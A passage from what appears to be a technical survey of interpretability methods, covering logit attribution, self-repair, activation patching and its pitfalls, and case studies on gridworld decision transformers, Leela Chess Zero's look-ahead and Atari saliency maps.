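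The usual remedy is to record $\sigma$ during the run and treat it as a constant. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) does this for a variant of normalisation that doesn't subtract the mean. With $\sigma$ fixed, the contributions add up to the logit difference that the network computed. But they don't exactly predict the effect of removing a component, because removing it would change $\sigma$ and so rescale all the other contributions.

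Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the size of this effect for a single logit, and the same formula holds for a difference. If a component contributes $c$ to a difference $\Delta$, and its removal changes the scale from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$, the new difference is

$$\Delta' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,(\Delta - c),$$

provided that no other component reacts and the constants cancel. Suppose $\Delta$ is 4.0, $c$ is 0.5 and the ratio of the scales is 1.02. The difference falls to 3.57, a loss of 0.43 instead of 0.50. If $\Delta$ is only 1.0, it falls to 0.51, a loss of 0.49. The error grows with the size of the difference that remains.

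Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error from holding $\sigma$ fixed in the language model GPT-2 Small. For every attention head, they compared the contribution at a fixed $\sigma$ with the true effect, found by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and recomputing $\sigma$. The two differed by 49 percent of the average true effect. They then trained the model further while replacing $\sigma$ with a constant in one normalisation layer at a time. This eliminated the error and made the model only slightly worse at predicting text.

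That 49 percent applies to the single logit of the correct next token. It does not carry over directly to a logit difference, because rescaling changes a single logit in proportion to its own size but changes a logit difference only in proportion to the difference. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) repeated its attributions of individual neurons by intervening on the model, and the results differed only in magnitude. A fixed $\sigma$ may therefore be good enough for finding the components that matter, even where the exact shares are off.

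### Networks without a running sum

In a network without residual connections, the layers don't add their outputs to a running sum, so the logit difference can be split exactly only among the units of the last hidden layer. Unit $i$ contributes $d_i h_i$, its activation $h_i$ times the matching entry $d_i$ of the preference direction.

The nonlinear function that almost every unit applies complicates the split one layer further back. A common one outputs the unit's total input, or zero if that input is negative. If one earlier channel sends such a unit +3 and another sends it -2, the unit outputs 1. With only the first channel it would output 3, and with only the second it would output 0. These separate outputs add up to 3 rather than 1, so dividing the 1 between the channels requires a further rule, such as the order in which to add them.

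*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that passes a picture of the maze through 15 convolutional layers and chooses among five actions. Some of its blocks add their output to their input, as a transformer's do, but there are nonlinear steps between the blocks. The logits are therefore not a simple sum of the blocks' outputs, which makes the logit difference hard to split among them. A researcher supervising work on the maze network raised this difficulty in a comment under Joseph's write-up. Mini and colleagues instead looked for channels that track the goal and changed those channels' activations.

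Recurrent networks, which carry activations from one step to the next, add another obstacle. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analysed an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Its recurrent layers multiply activations by one another:

$$c_{\text{new}} = f \odot c_{\text{old}} + i \odot j, \qquad h = o \odot \tanh(c_{\text{new}}).$$

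Here $f$, $i$, $j$ and $o$ are lists of numbers that the layer computes from its inputs, and $\odot$ multiplies lists entry by entry. If an entry of $i$ is 0.5 and the matching entry of $j$ is 0.8, their product is 0.4. Setting either entry to zero reduces the product to zero, so if we credited each entry with the drop caused by removing it, the credits would total 0.8, twice the actual product.

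The logits can be split exactly only as far back as the 256 hidden units of the MLP that follows the recurrent layers. Taufeeque and colleagues found the agent's plan in channels that come before those units. Previous work on the same agent had trained a linear readout to predict the next action directly from the last recurrent layer. An analyst could split that readout's scores exactly among the layer's channels, but the readout picked the network's action only 77.9 percent of the time, so the split would describe a policy that often acts differently from the one under study.

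### A decision transformer facing a wall

Joseph chose a network small and linear enough that the logit difference could be split exactly among its parts. In the grid task, Dynamic Obstacles, the agent earns up to 1 for reaching a goal square in the corner. Walking into a wall or an obstacle earns -1 and ends the episode. Joseph trained an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, stored the episodes it produced during training, and then trained decision transformers on them.

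The model chosen for analysis has a single layer with two attention heads and an MLP. It receives only the current observation and the reward-to-go. With a reward-to-go of 0.9, it goes to the goal. With 0, it avoids the goal, the walls and the obstacles. With -1, it still avoids the goal but not the obstacles. Joseph removed layer normalisation and the nonlinear functions that the original design uses to encode the inputs. The logit of forward minus the logit of right is therefore the sum of contributions from the encoded observation, the two heads and the MLP, apart from a term for the time step and any constants.

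The encoding is also linear, so the encoded observation's share of the difference splits further among the individual numbers in the agent's view. The view covers seven by seven squares, each described by an object code, a colour code and a door-state code, which this task does not use. For the square directly ahead, each unit of the object code adds 0.27 to the forward-minus-right logit difference, and each unit of the colour code subtracts 0.742.

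| Square ahead | Object code | Colour code | Calculation | Contribution to forward minus right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 × 1 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | 0.27 × 2 - 0.742 × 5 | -3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.27 × 6 - 0.742 × 2 | 0.14 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 0.27 × 8 - 0.742 × 1 | 1.42 |

Counting only the effect through these two inputs, replacing an empty square with a wall lowers the logit difference by 3.44, which divides the odds of forward over right by about 31. Replacing it with the goal roughly triples those odds. Replacing it with an obstacle lowers the difference by only 0.13, even though an obstacle is as deadly as a wall.

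The cause is the way the game numbers its objects. A single weight multiplies every object code, so an obstacle (code 6) counts as three quarters of a goal (code 8). A separate input for each kind of object would remove this constraint. Joseph also blames the numbering for the behavior of early versions of the model, which avoided both the goal and the obstacles until the training data included the last steps of episodes more often. The table leaves out the other 48 squares, many of which contribute in ways that Joseph could not fully interpret.

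Obstacle avoidance must come mostly from somewhere else, and Joseph located it by ablating one component at a time. Without head 1, the agent walked into obstacles at a reward-to-go of 0.9. Without head 0, it entered the goal from above at a reward-to-go of -1, whereas the intact agent avoids doing so. Head 0 did not keep the agent out of the goal when it approached from the left, but ablating the MLP in that case made the agent move towards the goal.

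Joseph also traced how head 1 works. The encoded reward-to-go points towards forward, with a dot product of about 1.13 with the preference direction. When the square ahead is empty, head 1 can attend to the reward-to-go and pass on some of this effect. When anything else is ahead, its attention shifts to the observation, where a high object code lowers the logit of forward. The 1.13 is calculated before the head transforms the encoded reward-to-go, so it is not the amount that the head adds.

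The logits of left and right mostly moved together, so leaving out left does little harm when explaining whether the agent moves ahead. The omission matters more for the agent's tendency to go round the grid clockwise, which Joseph also noticed, because that involves the choice between left and right. Explaining this tendency would require a second split along a different preference direction.

Joseph describes the analysis as a "proof of concept (and practice!)" and does not regard it as rigorous evidence. The training settings favoured an interpretable model, and the evidence is mostly example situations. Joseph says that success with one layer and three actions is only weak evidence that larger decision transformers will be interpretable.

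### Effects through later layers

A component can change the logit difference directly, through the last layer, or indirectly, by changing what later components compute. Logit attribution counts only the direct effect. For example, a head might write the position of the exit into the residual stream in a direction orthogonal to the preference direction, and a later MLP might use that information to favor moving left. The head's direct contribution would be zero, although the agent could not find the exit without it.

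The small decision transformer shows a milder version of this. When Joseph ablated head 0 or head 1, that head's push against forward disappeared and the MLP's shrank too. The MLP had been amplifying the heads' effect, so their direct contributions were smaller than their total effect.

The effect of ablating a component can also be smaller than its direct contribution. McGrath and colleagues found this for most prompts and layers in a language model with 7 billion parameters that completed factual statements. The two measures agreed poorly except in the late layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 substantially increased the contribution of attention layer 20, and several later MLPs lowered the logit of the predicted word less than they had before. A component's share can therefore differ from its importance for two reasons. Later components can remove its output during an ordinary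 run, and they can compensate when an experimenter ablates it.

### Erasure

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, traced the first process in a four-layer language model by following the output of one first-layer head through the residual stream. Almost all of it remained until the third layer, where six of the eight heads wrote roughly its opposite and removed about 90 percent of it. When the researchers hid the first head's output from those six heads, 91 percent of it remained after that layer, compared with 12 percent in a normal run. The six heads were therefore responding to what the first head had written.

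The erased output still receives a share of the logit difference. Across many pairs of top candidates for the next word, the erasing heads cancelled on average about 61 percent of the first head's apparent contribution. Janiak and colleagues wrote four prompts for which the first head seemed to favour the right answer. In one, the right answer was the alternative to the top of a cupboard, and the head's contribution favoured "bottom" over "top". When they gave the head unrelated text as input, its contribution hardly changed, so it could not have been using the prompt to find the answer. For four other heads with large contributions, the same replacement changed their contributions drastically.

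The shares still add up to the right total here, because the sum includes both the first head's positive share and the erasing heads' negative shares. But it is a mistake to read the positive share alone as the head's influence on the choice. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different right answers, which cancels a constant contribution, and checking attributions with activation patching. For an agent, the first of these would mean comparing states in which different actions are right.

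Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found related behaviour in five of seven families of language models, so the example of one head in one small model may not be an exception. They compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, using a measure that runs from -1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The average was about -0.2, so each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer added. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern. However, the measure covers the whole residual stream, and a reversal at right angles to the preference direction would not change the contributions to a given logit difference.

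### Self-repair

The second process, compensation after an ablation, is known as *self-repair*. Rushing and Nanda define it as the change in the logit minus the change in the ablated component's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in several language models on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete and varied so much from word to word that they doubted it had a single explanation. Normalisation accounted for perhaps 30 percent of it, because removing a head tends to shrink $\sigma$ and so enlarges the remaining contributions.

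Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, turned this into an exact account of a logit difference. Their prompts describe two people, say Mary and John, going to a store, where John gives something to someone. The model should continue with "Mary", and the measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Some heads copy the right name forward, and others, called copy-suppression heads, lower the logit of whichever name is in the lead. After an ablation of the copying heads,

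$$\text{loss at the output} = D - R - B - N,$$

where $D$ is the direct contribution removed, $R$ is the amount by which suppression weakens, $B$ is the net change in all other components' contributions, and $N$ is the effect of normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest copying heads set off 0.97 logits of compensation. Weaker suppression supplied 0.32, other components 0.51, and normalisation the remaining 0.14 or so.

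The amount of compensation varied with model size. In a model with 410 million parameters, removing 0.5 logits of direct contribution left the difference 0.05 higher than before, so an experimenter relying on ablation would conclude that those heads did nothing useful. In a model of the same family with 12 billion parameters, 0.38 of the 0.5 logits stayed lost. Most policy networks are far smaller than either model, but they do not necessarily compensate more; in Joseph's transformer, the MLP's response added to the loss.

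*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) addresses the same problem in attributions estimated from gradients. Its method raises the estimates for the parts of attention whose importance self-repair hides most.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute that anything switches on to repair the damage. They studied four language models that judge whether statements are true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carry just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons' activations in steps from the value for a true statement to the value for its false counterpart, or the reverse, rather than deleting the neurons. They tracked 81 later parts of the models, chosen because their weights link them to words for truth or falsity. For 68 of these, support for the verdict changed almost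 linearly with the size of the shift. Fifty-two of the 68 were counterweights, which oppose the main neurons and do so less as those neurons' signal weakens.

A backup that activates only after a failure would respond only past some threshold, so the straight lines support Ahmad and colleagues' interpretation within the range they tested. Ahmad and colleagues also attribute at most 4.5 percent of the response to normalisation. Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30 percent is compatible with this, because they removed whole heads and measured single logits, while Ahmad and colleagues shifted one or two neurons and measured a logit difference.

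If compensation comes from a counterweight that is already active in an ordinary run, it can appear as a negative contribution when that run's logit difference is split. In the junction example, head 1's -0.7 could be a counterweight to head 0's +1.4, or head 1 could push to the right independently of head 0. If it is a counterweight, removing head 0 would also weaken head 1's push to the right, and the logit difference would fall by less than 1.4. The contributions are identical in both cases, so we can only distinguish them by changing head 0's output and observing how head 1 responds.

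## Testing causes by replacing activations

Ablation sets a component's output to zero, a value that may never occur in ordinary play. Activation patching avoids this by replacing the output with the one the component produced on another input.

The two inputs should differ in one respect. Suppose the agent at the junction can now see the exit, which lies at the end of the left corridor in the first input and at the end of the right corridor in the second. The procedure has four steps:

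1. Run the network on the first input, save its activations, and compute the logit of left minus the logit of right. This is the *clean run*. The difference is 3.0.
2. Run the network on the second input. This is the *corrupted run*. The difference is -2.0.
3. Run the network on the second input again, but replace one activation, say the output of a certain head, with the one saved from the clean run. The later layers compute their outputs as usual.
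4. Measure the difference in this *patched run*. Say it is 1.5.

The *restored logit difference* is the share of the gap between the first two runs that the patch brings back:

$$\text{restored logit difference} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{1.5 - (-2.0)}{3.0 - (-2.0)} = 0.7.$$

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a value of 1 means it fully restored the clean difference. Patching detects only information that differs between the inputs. Patching a head that detects junctions would restore nothing here, because the agent is at a junction in both inputs, even though ablating that head might ruin the choice.

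Unlike the contributions in logit attribution, the shares of the gap that patching restores do not have to add up to 1. If a head locates the exit and a later MLP turns that location into a preference for left, patching either one alone may restore the whole gap.

The direction of the patch also matters, because an experimenter who patches in only one direction can miss important components. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish *denoising*, which puts clean activations into the corrupted run, from *noising*, which does the reverse. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Suppose the agent favours left only if one head signals that the exit is on the left and another signals that the corridor is open, and the corrupted input changes both facts. Denoising one head doesn't restore the preference, because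 the other still carries the wrong signal, but noising either head removes it. If instead either head alone is enough to produce the preference, denoising one restores it and noising one has no effect.

*Path patching*, a more targeted version of this method, replaces an earlier component's output only in the input to one chosen later component. The experimenter then checks whether the later component's contribution against the target action changes, which can show whether it offsets the earlier component.

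### When the ratio misleads

The denominator can be small. If the logit for left exceeds the logit for right by 0.3 in the clean run and by 0.1 in the corrupted run, the gap is only 0.2. A patch that shifts the difference by 0.1 then scores 0.5, the same as a shift of 2.5 in the first example. A few pairs of inputs with tiny gaps can also dominate an average over many pairs. Pairs in which the two inputs call for opposite actions usually avoid the problem.

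Values can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Zhang and Nanda (2023) write in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* only that the value "typically" lies within it. If a component opposes the target action in the clean run, restoring that component alone can give a value below 0, and restoring all the others can give a value above 1. Heimersheim and Nanda regard this as an unsolved problem for judging explanations. A list of components that leaves out half of the supporting ones and all of the opposing ones may appear to restore the behaviour completely.

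A patch that only disrupts the network can also produce an intermediate score. If the clean logit difference is 4 and the corrupted one is -4, a patch that makes all the logits about equal brings the difference to about 0, for a score of about 0.5.

The ratio also does not show the sign of the difference. In the first example, a greedy agent switches from right to left once the restored share exceeds 0.4. If the clean difference were 6 and the corrupted one 2, the agent would turn left at every restored share from 0 to 1.

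### A gridworld agent that has to remember

After the study of the small decision transformer that avoided obstacles, Joseph trained a larger one, MemoryDT, and described it in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*. In its task, the agent starts next to a key or a ball, which serves as the instruction, and walks down a corridor that ends with a key on one side and a ball on the other. It earns a reward only for going to the object that matches the instruction.

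Only the instruction and the arrangement of the two target objects vary, so the task has four versions. Swapping the instruction always changes the correct turn, which makes the task well suited to patching. An agent that walks straight down the corridor sees the instruction only in its first observation, four steps before it has to turn. MemoryDT can still use the instruction because its input covers the last nine time steps.

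MemoryDT has three layers with eight heads each and a residual stream of 256 numbers. Joseph trained it on 24,000 episodes from a recurrent agent that had learned the task. A third of the episodes were sampled at a temperature of 1 and the rest at 5, so that they included plenty of mistakes. Each kind of object has its own input at each square, which removes the problem with object codes in the earlier model.

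Joseph applied patching to a situation in which the model gives left and right nearly equal probability. The instruction is a key, the key is on the left and the ball is on the right, but the logit of left minus the logit of right is only -0.066. Changing the instruction to a ball moves this difference to -8.275, which makes right about 3,900 times as probable as left. The denominator, which is the gap between these two values, is therefore 8.2, well away from zero. Patching individual positions showed that information about the instruction moves from the first observation to the current one early in the network.

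Changing the reward-to-go instead moved the difference from -0.066 to -5.096. Patching the MLP in layer 1 restored 0.87 of this gap, bringing the difference to about -0.72, while patching the next MLP restored nothing. These results are compatible because the first MLP's output stays in the residual stream and can affect the logits without passing through the next MLP, although Joseph found them odd and suspected a mistake. A more serious concern is that the write-up may have swapped the reward-to-go labels of the two runs. It lists the hesitating run at 0 and the other at 0.90, but elsewhere describes the model as hesitating at about 0.9 and mostly turning right at 0.

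In *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, Joseph and Jay Bailey then tested an idea about how the model represents the instruction. The model has a learned vector for each kind of object at each square, and it encodes an observation by adding the vectors for everything in view. Joseph and Bailey took the vectors for keys and balls at squares where the instruction can appear and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. The vectors for keys lay toward one end of this direction and those for balls toward the other, whichever square they represented. Joseph and Bailey called this direction the instruction feature.

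If the model gets the instruction from the sum of these vectors, decoys should be able to override the real object. If the real object is a key, the decoys would be two balls, added to the first observation at squares where the instruction appears from other points in the maze. No training episode contained such an observation. Joseph and Bailey measured the effect at the end of the corridor with the same ratio, where 0 stood for the original observation and 1 for an observation with the instruction itself swapped.

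| Change to the first observation | Share of the full swap's effect |
|---|---|
| Two decoys | mostly 0.80 to 0.90, at best 0.92 |
| One decoy, first position (one case) | 0.43 |
| One decoy, second position (same case) | 0.03 |

In about half of the cases, a single decoy had roughly half the effect, as expected if the decoys' effects simply added up. In others, it had almost no effect.

The pair fell short of a full swap partly because it shifted the instruction feature less. To check that the feature was responsible, Joseph and Bailey changed its value directly in the encoded observation and plotted the left-right difference against it. The curves closely resembled those from the decoys. Some were nearly straight and others were S-shaped. An S-shaped curve could explain why one decoy has little effect but two have a large effect. With one arrangement of the targets and a high reward-to-go,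 reversing the feature did not reverse the preferred turn, which the ratio alone would not show.

The same decoys worked on a second model that had a different kind of MLP and was trained on the same recordings. In some situations, two decoys shifted this model's logit difference more than swapping the instruction did, giving values above 1.

### Future moves in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the policy network without the search, to test whether the network computes later moves internally or relies only on rules of thumb about the current position.

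The network is a transformer with 15 layers, 24 heads per layer and 109 million parameters. It has one sequence position for each of the 64 squares, and a move's logit depends only on the final activations at the squares the piece leaves and lands on. Jenner and colleagues could therefore patch one square at a time in one layer.

They started from 900,000 chess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and used a second network with only 390,000 parameters to find the hard ones. They discarded a puzzle if the small network gave any of the winning side's moves a probability above 10 percent, or if Leela gave any of them less than 50 percent. They also required the small network to give the opponent's reply at least 50 percent, so the line of play was predictable. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a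 rook to h4. The rook move is the third move, counting each player's turn separately.

The corrupted input for each puzzle was the same board with one small change. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept those that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10 percent while lowering the small network's log odds for it by no more than 0.2. They also excluded changes that made the position much better for the player, since these often create a different good move. From the rest, they took the change that affected the small network's output least. This procedure selects changes whose importance a weak player would overlook. The 10 percent threshold also ensures that Leela's log odds for the winning move differ by at least 2.2 between the two boards, because its probability on the original board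 is at least 50 percent.

Jenner and colleagues patched activations from the corrupted run into the clean one. They measured how far each patch lowered the log odds of the winning move against all other moves, and reported the drop itself rather than a ratio. The altered square mattered most in early layers, and the square where the first move lands mattered most in late layers. In the layers between, the square where the third move lands became important. Patching that square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent.

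Patching the most influential of the other 61 squares lowered the log odds by 0.55, which would reduce a probability of 50 percent to 37 percent. This is a demanding comparison because the researchers chose that square separately for each puzzle.

Information about the third move has to reach the square of the first move to influence the choice. When Jenner and colleagues patched one head at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest effect. Its attention pattern has 4,096 entries, one for each pair of squares. In 29.8 percent of puzzles, the largest entry was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this entry to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect.

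Other heads attend along the lines on which a particular piece moves. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, Jenner and colleagues took the heads for the piece making that move and cut the connections from its landing square to every square except the one it came from, so that the network could still represent the move but had less access to its consequences. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of these puzzles. Cutting the heads for other pieces had little effect.

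These experiments show that the network uses information about later moves in some positions. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles likely to require this, so the results do not show how often it happens in ordinary games. The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83 percent of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47 percent of the original collection. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles, where cutting the single entry in L12H12 even mattered less than cutting all the others.

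In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied this dependence further by grouping puzzles by which moves land on the same square. L12H12 was the most important head when the first two moves shared a landing square and the third went elsewhere. No head stood out when all three squares differed. In longer puzzles, patching the landing square of the fifth move often mattered too, and the seventh move seemed to be near the limit of what the network represents.

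Cruz also patched activations in 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which Leela chose about half the time. Patching the third-move square of one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move. This is a negative reduction in log odds, the measure used by Jenner and colleagues, and here it suggests that the network weighs two continuations against each other. Cruz does not claim to have settled whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

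### Finding a move without playing it

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied puzzles that it gets wrong. They used a version of the *logit lens*, which computes the move probabilities the network would produce if the layers after a given layer added nothing. In many puzzles, the correct move was the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They called these *forgotten puzzles* and collected 8,648 of them, using criteria similar to Jenner and colleagues'.

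The network does not play the correct move in these puzzles, but it still gives the move some probability, so interventions can change the move's log odds. In one forgotten checkmate, setting the single entry in L12H12 to zero lowered the correct move's probability from 5.8 to 1.0 percent. This is a drop of less than five percentage points, but the log odds fell by 1.79, almost as much as the average drop from patching the third-move square in solved puzzles.

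Patching gave much the same pattern in forgotten puzzles as in solved ones, with somewhat smaller effects. The single entry mattered more than the other 4,095 together in 61.6 percent of cases. The network therefore still represented and used the winning line, but something else outweighed it. The last MLP is the most likely cause, because 63.4 percent of the puzzles were still solved just before it.

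Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela had learned to prefer safe play. In 87.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3 percent Leela chose a quiet move instead. To test this, they used positions from ordinary games to compute a direction in the activations along which Leela gives less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. Shifting the activations along this direction at layer 13 recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

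This is good evidence that such a preference contributes. But the same shift also solved 34.4 percent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, so it does more than undo a late override. Bold moves also work more often in puzzles than in ordinary positions.

The network's value output, which forecasts the result of the game, rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose in 97.0 percent of forgotten puzzles. The training objective also favoured the correct move. Leela's policy learns to imitate the results of a search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1 percent of its weight on average. They conclude that the network applied a habit that works in most games to positions where the habit fails.

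### How the measure changes the conclusion

Most comparisons of patching measures come from language models. Zhang and Nanda re-examined an influential claim that GPT-2 XL completes sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" by retrieving the fact mainly at the last token of the subject. They patched MLPs at each token and divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total effect at the middle subject tokens.

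| Corrupted input | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another landmark, such as the Colosseum | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| The same landmark with random noise added | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token is clearly the most important when measured by probability, but when measured by logit difference its lead is small, and with noise the middle tokens matter more. The experiments patch the same activations of the same model, so a result reported with only one measure may reflect that measure rather than the model.

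Measuring probability can also miss components that oppose the right answer. Zhang and Nanda showed this with the prompts about Mary and John, where one head in GPT-2 Small is known to lower the logit of the right name. The average probability of that name in the corrupted run was only 0.03, so patching the head could lower it by at most 0.03, too little to stand out from the other heads. They detected the head using the logit difference, which has no lower limit.

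The choice of corrupted input matters just as much. In an ordinary run on these prompts, the heads that copy the right name give it 0.58 of their attention on average. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to a name, the heads split their attention between the two names, giving 0.26 to one and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the outputs of a group of earlier heads that guide the copying heads then recovered only 0.49 of the logit difference. The same patch recovered 1.04 when they swapped one name for the other instead of adding noise. They suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing the information, and they recommend swapping in a similar input whenever possible. The changed instruction in MemoryDT and the altered chessboards are both swaps of this kind.

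### States that the network never reaches

Even when both inputs are ordinary, a patched run can contain a combination of activations that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this for patches of individual neurons in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activations of two neurons always lie within a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin, and that the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both occur. Combining the first neuron's value from one run with the second's from the other can give (1, 1), which is outside the circle. With enough patches, some combinations will fall outside a region of any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

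An unusual state created by a patch may be harmless if later layers ignore the direction in which it is unusual, because the output is then the same as for an ordinary state. Grant and colleagues contrast this with "pernicious" cases, where the unusual state activates a pathway that the network never uses on ordinary inputs. The patch can then produce the expected answer through that pathway instead of the usual one. This may undermine a claim about how the network normally chooses an action without undermining the claim that the intervention changes the action.

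Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a small example of the pernicious kind. It involves *subspace patching*, which replaces only an activation's position along one direction and leaves the rest unchanged. A network takes a number $x$, computes the three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit varies with the input but affects nothing. The second could affect the output but is always 0.

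Suppose the network runs on 1, with hidden values (1, 0, 1), and the experimenter patches in information from a run on 3, with hidden values (3, 0, 3). The chosen direction mixes the first two units equally, so matching the second run along it means adding 1 to each of them, which gives (2, 1, 1). The output is now 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, as if the input had been 3. The patch appears to succeed completely even though the third unit is still 1. The output changed because the difference in the first unit activated the second, which the network does not normally use.

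Makelov and colleagues then found this illusion in GPT-2 Small, again with the prompts about Mary and John. They used *distributed alignment search*, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. They measured the percentage of the right name's lead that a patch removes. At 100 percent the two names are tied, and above 100 percent the wrong name is ahead.

| What the patch replaced | Lead removed |
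|---|---|
| All activations inside the MLP of layer 8 | -8% |
| One trained direction in those activations | 46.7% |
| The part of that direction that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% |
| One trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |

Replacing all the activations inside the MLP slightly increased the correct name's lead, but replacing them along a single direction removed almost half of it. The third row shows the test for the illusion, which drops the part of the direction that cannot reach the output. This would have made little difference if the direction had carried information that the network uses, but it reduced the effect by more than two thirds. Further checks supported the idea that the direction in the residual stream plays a real role in the model's computation.

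Joseph and Bailey's instruction feature also lies along a single direction, but they found it from the structure of the input vectors rather than by searching for whatever changes the output, which makes the illusion less likely. Unusual states are still possible, since MemoryDT's training never included a first observation with three instruction objects.

Makelov and colleagues expected the illusion to occur in many MLP layers, but Wu and colleagues disputed this. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) made the question testable by adding hidden pathways to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behaved as before. When a patch changed the sign of the logit difference as intended, Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off and check whether the patch still worked.

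Trained directions were especially likely to rely on the planted pathways, because training selects the direction with the largest effect, even if that effect comes from a shortcut. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", when the planted pathways produced visibly unusual activity in individual neurons, 81 to 100 percent of the successes of distributed alignment search depended mostly on those pathways.

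A common safeguard is to check whether a patched activation lies far from ordinary ones. The software library *reward-lens* does this with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the average relative to the usual spread in each direction. By default, it flags distances above 2 and labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference. The distance threshold looks too low for large components. If a component's 768 activations follow a normal distribution, an ordinary point lies at a distance of about 28 by the library's formula.

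Liu and Chen found that the Mahalanobis distance did not consistently identify which successful patches relied on a planted pathway. Simpler distances to nearby ordinary activations did worse than chance on the pronoun task, because the misleading patches tended to lie closer to ordinary activations than the genuine patches did.

Liu and Chen's alternative runs the patched network again while holding every neuron after the patch within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the logit difference disappears. The method was good at detecting pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. It was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, and Liu and Chen regard that case as unsolved.

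In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful patches showed signs of relying on unusual activity in later neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and Chen ran a search that excluded the directions the model normally uses to choose between singular and plural verbs, and about 30 percent of the search's successes depended on unusual activity in later neurons. These are unconfirmed candidates for the illusion, because an unmodified model has no planted pathway to switch off as a test.

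## Tracing the choice to parts of the observation

Unlike ablation and patching, which change the inside of a network, *perturbation saliency* changes the observation. An experimenter blurs or removes one part of the picture, runs the network again and records how much the output changes. Repeating this across the picture gives a *saliency map*, in which the brightest areas are those where the alteration changed the output most. The method needs only the network's inputs and outputs.

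Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, developed a widely used version for actor-critic agents that play Atari games. They mix each frame $I$ with a blurred copy of itself:

$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + \text{blur}(I) \odot M.$$

The mask $M$ is strongest at one pixel and fades out around it. If it covers the ball in Pong, the ball blurs and its position becomes less certain. A grey square would also hide the ball, but it would add edges and a colour that the network might react to. Greydanus and colleagues blur around every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 runs for a frame of 80 by 80 pixels.

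Greydanus and colleagues blur only the current frame, although their agents have a recurrent layer that remembers earlier ones. As the agent lines up its paddle for a winning shot in Pong, the map highlights the paddle and hardly marks the ball. They infer that the agent exploits the game's predictability and needs to watch little besides the paddle. But the agent's memory may already hold the ball's path, so the choice could depend heavily on the ball without the map showing it.

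### Which change to record

Greydanus and colleagues score a region by half the squared distance between the two lists of logits:

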